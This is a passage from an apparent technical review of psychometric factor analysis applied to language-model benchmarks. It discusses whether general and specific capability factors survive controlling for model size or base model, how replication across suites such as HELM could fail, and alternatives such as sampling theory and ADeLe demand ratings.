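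However, this comparison changes both whether the scores are transformed and whether size is included. Kearns fitted all four combinations, and the other results suggest a different explanation.

| Scores | Size in the model | Share of common variance, largest factors | R² with log parameters | RMSEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | 0.089 |
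| Logit | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 | 0.062 |
| Logit | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 | 0.068 |

The 41% appears in the third row, before size enters the model. Adding size changes the shares by at most one percentage point. The transform therefore seems to break up the dominant factor, with almost no contribution from size.

The R² column doesn't fit the proxy argument either. Parameter count explains 47% of the variance in the supposed proxy but 55% of the variance in one of the factors that Kearns accepts as a capability.

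The transform also doesn't rule out a general tendency for models to do well or badly. It keeps the order of the models on each subtask, so the rank correlations between subtasks, which average 0.64, stay essentially the same. It changes how the analysis divides up that shared variation. Kearns's factors can correlate with each other, so some of it may now be in those correlations. If the two largest factors in the final model had only size in common, they would correlate at about 0.46. A higher correlation would suggest a general factor beyond size.

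### What is left after removing parameter count

Kearns also controlled for model size directly. For each subtask, Kearns fitted a logistic curve that predicts a model's score from its parameter count, then correlated the prediction errors across subtasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, but it should have nearly vanished if the general factor were only a proxy for parameter count. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. If these values come from an ordinary correlation matrix of 19 subtasks, that is a drop from 62% to 49% of the total variance.

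Model size alone cannot explain how strongly the subtasks correlate. Parameter count explained between 12% of the variance in a subtask (Web of lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth) and 52% (Ruin names, about humorous changes to names). If parameter count were all that two subtasks had in common, their correlation could be no higher than about 0.52. The average correlation is 0.64, and the two subtasks about looking up the properties of listed objects correlate at 0.93.

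The fit statistics are less decisive than the thesis suggests. With transformed scores, adding size lowered the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is similar to the Bayesian information criterion, by about 3,300, a large improvement for five extra parameters. This shows that a model's size helps predict its scores, but that would be true whether size influenced a real general ability or produced a spurious one.

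The misfit measured by χ² rose from 1,547 to 2,127 when model size was added. The published RMSEA values imply 86 degrees of freedom without size and 100 with it. The additional 14 come from requiring size to affect the 19 subtasks only through the five factors. The rise in χ² suggests that this requirement is wrong for some subtasks, meaning that a small and a large model with identical factor scores would still have different expected scores on them. This is a failure of measurement invariance, and analysts should test for it when comparing suites with different ranges of model size.

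The main practical claim in Kearns's thesis is about prediction. Kearns leaves out one subtask at a time, estimates capabilities from the other 18, and fits the relationship between those capabilities and the omitted subtask's scores, using only the lowest 80% of those scores. Kearns then uses the fit to predict the top 20%.

| Predictor | Average squared error on the top 20% |
| --- | --- |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
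| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, although they come from the same subtasks. A paired test on the published errors is more sensitive, but its result is still not significant (p ≈ 0.18). About 70% of the total improvement comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences.

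Even a clear win would not have shown that accounting for size was what helped. The structured model also has an error term for each subtask and uses transformed scores, whereas the components came from raw ones. The more informative row is the last. Parameter count alone did much worse than the components, so the components must carry a good deal of information that parameter count doesn't. (They also had an advantage, with five predictors against one.)

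Kearns describes the three large factors in the final model as capabilities that appear at successive model sizes. The first loads on counting and looking things up in a table, the second on sarcasm and common-sense judgement, and the third on keeping track of objects through many steps. But the factors could also correspond to easy, medium and hard tasks. Scores on easy tasks rise among small models and then level off, while scores on hard tasks stay near chance until the models are large. A linear factor model may need several factors to fit such curves, even if only one ability underlies them. Before matching these factors to another suite's, an analyst should check whether they separate tasks by content or only by difficulty.

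### Treating the base model as a confounder

Kearns's results rule out parameter count as the whole explanation, but parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Google's Gemma-2-9B has about a twentieth as many parameters as BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion, but it was trained on 8 trillion tokens, compared with BLOOM's 366 billion. Training Gemma took slightly more compute by Ruan and colleagues' formula (4.3 × 10²³ operations, against 3.9 × 10²³). Some of the correlation that Kearns found after removing the effect of parameter count may therefore come from differences in training data and compute.

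Comparing only models with the same base model avoids much of this problem, because fine-tuned versions of one base model share its size, architecture and original training. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They treat the base model as a confounder, a common cause that can make two capabilities look related when neither affects the other. For example, if models built on Qwen2.5 are better than models built on Llama 3 at both mathematics and following instructions, the two skills will correlate when all the models are pooled, even if they are unrelated among the fine-tuned versions of each base model.

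They used the six main benchmarks of leaderboard version 2. They inferred the base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 models from names, architectures and parameter counts, because the leaderboard's own "base model" column often lists a model that is itself a fine-tune.

Jin and colleagues' first test is close to a replication across base models. They took the eight most common bases, extracted three principal components from the fine-tuned versions of each, and measured the distance between the resulting spaces, with 0 meaning identical. The spaces for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were all within 0.03 of each other. Those for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were all at least 0.23 from those five. A pooled analysis hides this split and is also less accurate. When Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B, they predicted those scores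 more accurately from other models with that base than from the whole leaderboard.

### A three-step ordering of capabilities

Jin and colleagues then tried to find out which capabilities affect which. Their method rests on three assumptions:

- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few capabilities, and the weights are the same for every base model.
- Within one base model, capabilities affect each other in a fixed order, without loops and in straight-line relationships. The strength of these effects can differ between base models.
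- Each capability also has its own source of variation, independent of the others and not normally distributed.

Under these assumptions, researchers can infer the order of the capabilities from differences between base models. The first capability is the same mixture of benchmark scores in every base model. The second capability's mixture is the same across base models only after subtracting some amount of the first, which can vary by base model. The third requires subtracting amounts of both the first and second. The researchers tried every possible order and kept the one that left the sources of variation closest to independent.

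The best result came from over 1,500 models built on four bases: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. It has three capabilities in this order:

1. General problem-solving, which draws mainly on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro.
2. Instruction following, which corresponds closely to IFEval.
3. Advanced mathematics, which is almost identical to the leaderboard's MATH score.

The remaining dependence between the sources was 0.04, where 0 would be a perfect fit. This is a good fit, but the researchers chose the four base models partly because those models produced it. They left out Qwen2-7B, which has nearly the same principal components as the others, because the fit was best without it. The lines they fitted between the capabilities and single benchmarks also fit some other base models poorly. They limit their causal conclusions to the four base models they chose.

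The data can show that the link between two capabilities is stronger in one base model than in another, but not how strong it is on average. This is because the method can't distinguish a capability from the same capability plus a fixed multiple of an earlier one. For example, if we add some general problem-solving to the instruction-following factor, the fit is equally good, but the link between the two becomes stronger by the same amount in every base model. Among these equally good fits, Jin and colleagues chose the one in which each factor lines up best with a single benchmark.

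### Checking the order by fine-tuning

If the ordering is right, training a model to follow instructions should improve its mathematics but not change its general problem-solving, because problem-solving comes earlier in the order. Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four base models on IFEval's instructions, with answers written by GPT-4. The table shows percentage scores before and after fine-tuning.

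| Base model | IFEval | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 |

Mathematics scores improved for the two Qwen models but not for the other two. Llama's score on BIG-Bench Hard, which should have stayed the same, rose by as much as the larger Qwen model's score on MATH. With one run per model and changes this small, the table is weak evidence for the second link in the chain. Jin and colleagues also point to larger gains in mathematics among the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models, such as a rise from 29% to 55% for Qwen2.5-14B. But those models had various kinds of further training, some of which probably included mathematics.

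The first capability most resembles a general factor, but it is the least stable of the three. In their blog post of the same title (2025), Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues describe adding two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The second and third capabilities stayed much the same, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so a model could score high on it by following instructions badly. The researchers accept that the link from the first capability to the second is sensitive to the choice of base models.

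There is better evidence that general problem-solving depends mostly on pretraining. A curve based on pretraining compute and whether the model had been fine-tuned explained 57% of the variance in BIG-Bench Hard scores across base and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuned models scored about 1.7 points lower than base models with the same pretraining compute. Even fine-tuning directly on BIG-Bench Hard produced only a marginal gain.

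That finding also limits what comparing models with the same base can show. If fine-tuning hardly changes general ability, these models will differ little in it, and range restriction will make a general factor look weak. Conversely, a badly fine-tuned model may get worse at everything, and a few such models could create a general factor that has nothing to do with size or skill.

### Whether to remove size at all

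Kearns thinks size should be separated from capabilities because it is a known design choice, and an analysis that only rediscovers it has not measured a capability. This is a reasonable objection to treating the general factor as a new discovery about language models. But size may matter because it makes models more capable. Muscle mass makes people stronger, and we wouldn't remove its effect before measuring their strength. Ilić and Gignac take a similar view, comparing parameters to the density of neurons in the brain, although they add that other characteristics must also be involved.

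Three possibilities are worth distinguishing:

| Explanation | Correlations between benchmarks with size held constant |
| --- | --- |
| Size improves many separate skills, which share no other cause | Disappear |
| Size fully determines one general ability | Disappear |
| Size is one of several causes of a general ability | Shrink but remain |

Controlling for model size can't distinguish the first two explanations, because both predict that the correlations will disappear. In Kearns's data the correlations only shrank, so both explanations fail, at least if size means parameter count. The third is the most natural reading, but separate skills that all benefit from better training data would produce the same pattern, because data quality would be a second shared cause.

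Experiments could help here more than further adjustments to leaderboard data. A developer could train models of the same size on different mixtures of text and see whether scores on unrelated benchmarks still rise and fall together. If adding mathematical text improved only mathematics scores, separate skills would be the better explanation.

The decision is easier when comparing two suites, because an analyst can report the results both with and without controlling for size. Suppose the general factor from each suite correlates at 0.7 with log size. The two factors will correlate at 0.49 even if they have nothing else in common. An observed correlation of 0.5, about what Holm and colleagues found between Danish and English suites, would fall to 0.02 with size held constant. A correlation of 0.8 would fall only to 0.61, which would be much better evidence that the factors share something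 besides size.

Training compute is the better measure to hold constant when developers have published enough to estimate it, and parameter count is the fallback. The analyst should give each model family its own intercept, then repeat the comparison within any base model that has enough fine-tuned versions in both suites. The results should also include the unadjusted correlation, because someone choosing a model wants to know which one is more capable, even if the reason is its size.

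## What a failed or successful replication would show

If the factors found in HELM did not appear in a second suite, the cause could be the models, the benchmarks or the analysis, and most of these causes would not be evidence against the factors. A successful replication would also be ambiguous, because a general factor can appear in every suite even if no general ability produces it.

### Finding the cause of a failure

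| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few models | Agreement is poor, but its confidence interval is very wide | Draw pairs of small samples from the larger suite. They should disagree with each other about as much |
| Different coverage | One factor is missing and the others match | Delete the benchmarks that have no counterpart in the second suite. The factor should disappear from the first suite too |
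| Different model populations | The shared benchmarks correlate differently in the two suites | Rerun both analyses on the same models, or on samples matched for family, date and spread of ability. Agreement should return |
| Different analytic choices | The shared benchmarks correlate similarly, but the factors differ | Rerun both analyses with the same settings. Agreement should return |
| No stable structure | Agreement stays low, with a narrow interval, after all the other checks | Swap some benchmarks for others meant to test the same ability. The factors should change even within one suite |

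The first step should be to rerun both analyses with the same settings, which needs no new data. The correlations between shared benchmarks are also quick to compare. If GSM8K and HellaSwag correlate at 0.5 in one suite and 0.9 in the other, rotating the factors cannot reconcile the two results. The models probably differ, or the suites run the same benchmarks in different ways, and testing one set of models under both protocols would show which explanation is right.

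Only the last cause counts against the factors, and it is easy to settle on it too early. A congruence coefficient of 0.60 is inconclusive if its interval runs from 0.20 to 0.93, but it would be a real failure if the interval ran from 0.54 to 0.66 and both suites had enough suitable benchmarks and models. Several causes can also act together. HELM and the observational-scaling dataset differ in their models, benchmarks, software and published methods, so a mismatch between them would mean very little.

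Sometimes even the data from a single suite can't determine the structure. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures using individual questions from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and more than 4,000 models. They assessed each structure by its fit, measured with RMSEA (lower is better), and by how well it predicted held-out answers. The last column gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher predicted probability of being correct than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

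| Structure | RMSEA | Prediction of held-out answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor above six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

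Three structures have the same RMSEA, and the one with the best fit is among the worst at prediction. The structure with six unrelated factors fits worst but ties for the best predictions. Two teams could therefore defend different structures for the same leaderboard, and an analyst who fitted only one structure to each suite might never notice the alternatives. It is safer to fit several structures to both suites and check whether the same ones do well in each.

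### HELM's missing language-modelling factor

HELM's language-modelling factor has not appeared in any other suite. Three next-word prediction tasks and BLiMP account for 79% of its squared loadings, and the next highest loading is 0.45, for Dyck, a bracket-matching task. If we deleted those four tasks, the factor would almost certainly disappear from HELM itself. The difference in tasks between suites is therefore enough to explain why the factor is missing elsewhere, and nobody has tried to replicate it on a suite where it could appear.

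Even with that gap filled, the factor may depend on HELM's particular models. For example, Burnell and colleagues found a negative correlation between the factor and instruction tuning. In the published factor scores, removing the two smallest InstructGPT models weakens this correlation from −0.50 to −0.29 (95% interval −0.60 to 0.10).

Among the 21 models without instruction tuning, the five openly available ones have the highest factor scores, and the gap between them and the other 16 accounts for about 65% of the variance in scores. The open models may be better at predicting text, but two of them, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, were trained on The Pile, which is also one of the three text collections in the test. HELM's probabilities for the closed models also had to come through their developers' services and may not be fully comparable.

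A fair replication would need at least three next-word prediction tests on text that none of the models had trained on, and a mix of open, closed, base and instruction-tuned models. The same person should calculate all the probabilities in the same way. Adding a grammar test in which models write their answers would also help. If that test loaded on the factor too, the factor would be more than a by-product of scoring by probability.

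### What failure would cost

If the factors failed to replicate, names such as "reasoning" would lose much of their support. In the terms Kearns takes from psychology, a capability needs convergent validity, meaning that tests of it correlate with one another, and discriminant validity, meaning that they correlate less with tests of other things. If mathematics benchmarks correlated no more with each other than with history quizzes, a separate mathematical ability would explain nothing that general performance didn't. A reasoning factor found in only one suite has met these requirements only for that suite's tasks and models.

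If the factors failed to replicate, individual results would still hold, such as a model solving 90% of a set of competition problems. But we could no longer say that the model is "good at reasoning" and expect this to hold for reasoning tasks in general. This matters outside research too, because Kearns notes that the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators may assess using benchmarks.

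A failed replication would also cast doubt on reduced test sets. Burnell and colleagues suggest replacing dozens or hundreds of tasks with a few that measure comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Choosing the task with the highest loading on each HELM factor would give us XSUM, TwitterAAE and TruthfulQA. Many developers no longer release the probabilities that TwitterAAE requires. TruthfulQA, the only reasoning test of the three, had the lowest loading of any test on Ilić's general factor for the Open LLM Leaderboard. The three tasks might summarise HELM well but still be a poor guide to a model's results on other benchmarks.

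Ruan and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for a small set of models on which other researchers could test new methods. They chose the models that minimise the expected prediction error across the whole space of three components. This criterion gives the same models however the components are named or rotated. Using 12 of their 47 training models, they got nearly the same forecasts as with all 47. An analyst could choose benchmarks in the same way, although a set chosen from one suite would still need testing on another.

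### Prediction without interpretable factors

Forecasts can survive even if the named factors don't. The equation that Ruan and colleagues use to predict a model's accuracy on a new task is roughly

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where the S values are the model's scores on the three components, the β values are weights fitted to other models' results, α is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the answer between 0 and 1.

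Rotation changes the scores and the weights but not their weighted sum. For example, if a model scores 1.0 and 0.5 on two components with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.6 + 0.4, or 1.0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the scores to 1.06 and −0.35 and the weights to 0.99 and 0.14, but the sum is still 1.0. This holds as long as the analyst keeps all the components and leaves the weights free. Dropping a component because it was hard to interpret could change the forecasts.

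To test such forecasts, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to 47 base models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included three-digit subtraction, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had described as abilities that appear suddenly in large models. The components predicted the stronger models' results much more accurately than training compute did. For agentic tasks, they held out the top 10% of models. The forecasts were accurate, but the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

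The best evidence comes from forecasts that Ruan and colleagues published in advance. They fixed their equations in May 2024, and that September they checked the forecasts against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts matched the results well. This test is more convincing than the earlier ones, since they had chosen to use three components partly because three worked best in most of their experiments.

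These forecasts use results on easy tests to predict results on harder ones, so someone must first run the new model on the standard benchmarks. They also come from a single collection of benchmarks. To replicate them across suites, an analyst could extract components from each suite, use each set separately to predict the same models' results on the same outside task, and compare the errors. The two suites could predict the task equally well even if none of their factors matched.

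### Causes and summaries

If the replication succeeds and a general factor appears in every suite, that factor could cause the scores or only summarize them. Psychologists call a factor reflective if they take it to be a real attribute that causes performance, and formative if it is a consequence of performance, as Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) explain in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

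Temperature and a price index are examples of the two. Ten thermometers in a room agree because the temperature causes all their readings, and removing one doesn't change the temperature. A price index is calculated from the prices of bread, rent and so on. It can be very useful, but a rise in the index doesn't make bread more expensive, and leaving out rent produces a different index.

In the factor model x = Lf + e, benchmark scores depend on the factors, as thermometer readings depend on temperature. A leaderboard's average score instead depends on the individual scores, as a price index depends on prices. Hardy and colleagues point out that the two approaches imply opposite causal directions, even when their diagrams otherwise look alike. A good fit doesn't show which direction is right, because a summary of correlated scores can also fit well.

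### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

In 1916, Thomson explained g by proposing that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes, or "bonds". Psychologists call this sampling theory.

Many unrelated processes can together produce the invented correlations from the beginning of this reference. Suppose there are 1,000 independent processes, equally variable across models, and a model's score on a benchmark is the sum of its strengths in the processes that benchmark uses. Arithmetic uses 810 of them, logic 656, reading 504 and trivia 360, all chosen at random. Arithmetic and logic will share about 531 processes, so their correlation will be about 531 / √(810 × 656), or 0.73, as in the original table. In general, if two benchmarks use shares p₁ and p₂ of the processes, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). The square roots of the four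 shares, 0.90, 0.81, 0.71 and 0.60, therefore act as loadings. A factor analysis would find one general factor with these loadings, even though the scores come from 1,000 unrelated processes.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the positive correlations in such a model as a measurement artefact, because they would vanish if each test measured only one thing, but adds that such tests seem impossible to make. Benchmarks have the same problem, since even a simple arithmetic benchmark requires a language model to understand the question and give its answer in the right form.

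Conway and colleagues see two main weaknesses in Thomson's theory. It leaves the bonds undefined, and it doesn't include broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between the individual tests and the general factor. Kovacs and Conway tried to correct both with process overlap theory, published in 2016. They distinguish processes needed in only one area, such as spatial ones, from executive processes, such as focusing attention, that are useful in many areas. In their theory, no single process is needed for every question, but a general factor still appears because many tests draw on the same executive processes.

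In the theory, the probability of a correct answer is also the product of one term for each area the question involves, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a language model understands 60% of the questions on a mathematics test and can do the calculations for 90% of them. If these are independent, it will get 54% right, and perfect calculation would raise its score only to 60%. Poor understanding of questions would also lower its scores on other benchmarks, which would make the scores correlate. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that one executive process can't offset a weakness in another.

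The theory is about people, and language models may have nothing like executive attention. Still, Burnell and colleagues cite it to explain why HELM's three factors correlate, suggesting that complex tasks tend to need several abilities at once. Two of these researchers also worked on the 2021 paper with Kovacs.

### The realist reply

Realists about general intelligence think the general factor, g, is an ability that people have. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this as the view that a higher level of g causes better performance on many tests. Realists can point to the correlations above 0.95 between g factors from independent test batteries, and to how well g predicts education, job performance and health.

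Both facts matter, but neither rules out sampling. If every test uses a random half of the processes, the total scores from two separate batteries of 20 tests should correlate at about 0.95. A summary score can also predict outcomes well if school and work draw on the same processes as the tests. Conway and colleagues cite simulations by David Bartholomew and others in which either account was statistically sufficient to explain why all the tests correlate.

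A realist might add that nearly all language models use the same basic design, the transformer, and learn by predicting text, which makes a shared mechanism plausible. But factor analysis detects only differences between models, so the realist needs a mechanism that works better in some models than in others.

Krakauer proposes testing whether the groups of benchmarks left after removing the general factor stay the same from one generation of models to the next. If they do, they probably reflect how the models work, and if they change, they probably reflect which models are in the sample. On four benchmarks, four of the six correlations between residual scores kept the same sign in two successive periods. With a fifth benchmark added, the correlation between the residual scores for MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer calls the results mixed.

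The stable signs are weaker evidence than they look, because all four were negative and removing the general component makes most pairs correlate negatively regardless of the models (with four benchmarks, the average correlation must be about −0.33). The change for MATH and GPQA is also uncertain, since there were only seven models in each period. Even perfectly stable groups would fit sampling theory, because the same benchmarks would presumably keep using the same processes.

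Narrow experiments would be more informative. If we trained a model only to understand long questions, sampling theory predicts gains only on the benchmarks that need this skill. If the training instead raised a single general ability, every benchmark should improve roughly in proportion to its loading. Broad changes such as more pretraining can't separate the two theories, because if all 1,000 processes in our example improved equally, the gains would also be proportional to the loadings.

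In the nearest existing example, fine-tuning by Jin and colleagues greatly improved instruction following but hardly changed scores on BIG-Bench Hard. The fine-tuning therefore did not improve a general ability, though the experiments don't rule out that one exists.

### Rating what tasks demand

Another approach starts from the tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate how much of each ability a question demands, then find what level of demand a model can handle. They call the method ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels).

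GPT-4o assigns most of the ratings, following written rubrics. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same approach to choose smaller test sets, lists 16 scales, including quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science. Each question gets a rating from 0 to 5 on every scale. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly at level 1 of quantitative reasoning, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4. Its ability on that scale is 3, the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

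This result is attractive mainly because it depends on one model's answers, whereas a factor score can change when someone adds other models to the table or removes them. Kearns doubts that language models form a stable population, because developers may release only the versions that test well and new models quickly replace old ones. Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't need a population. Their scales also have a meaning from the start, whereas researchers have to name factors after finding them.

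In exchange, Zhou and colleagues have to assume that they chose the right scales. Their scales draw on human psychology, research on animals and earlier work on AI, and they acknowledge that every such list is "culture-laden". A language model's abilities might divide quite differently. The method also relies on GPT-4o to rate what each question demands. They compare its ratings with those of people and other language models, but even perfect agreement would not prove that the ratings describe what a question demands of a machine.

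The choice of questions still matters. If most questions that need advanced quantitative reasoning are also very long, a model that does poorly on long texts will seem bad at mathematics. And because each profile describes only one model, it can't show whether the scales measure separate abilities. Two scales might rise and fall together across all models, and we would need to test many models to find out.

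The two approaches can therefore check each other. The ability labels that Burnell and colleagues gave the HELM tasks are a simple version of demand rating. If researchers rated every task in HELM and in a second suite on the same scales, they could predict which tasks should load together before running a factor analysis, even if the suites shared no models or benchmarks. If the tasks on HELM's "reasoning" factor had high reasoning demands, and tasks with similar demands formed a factor in the second suite, the name would have separate support from the ratings and the factor analysis.
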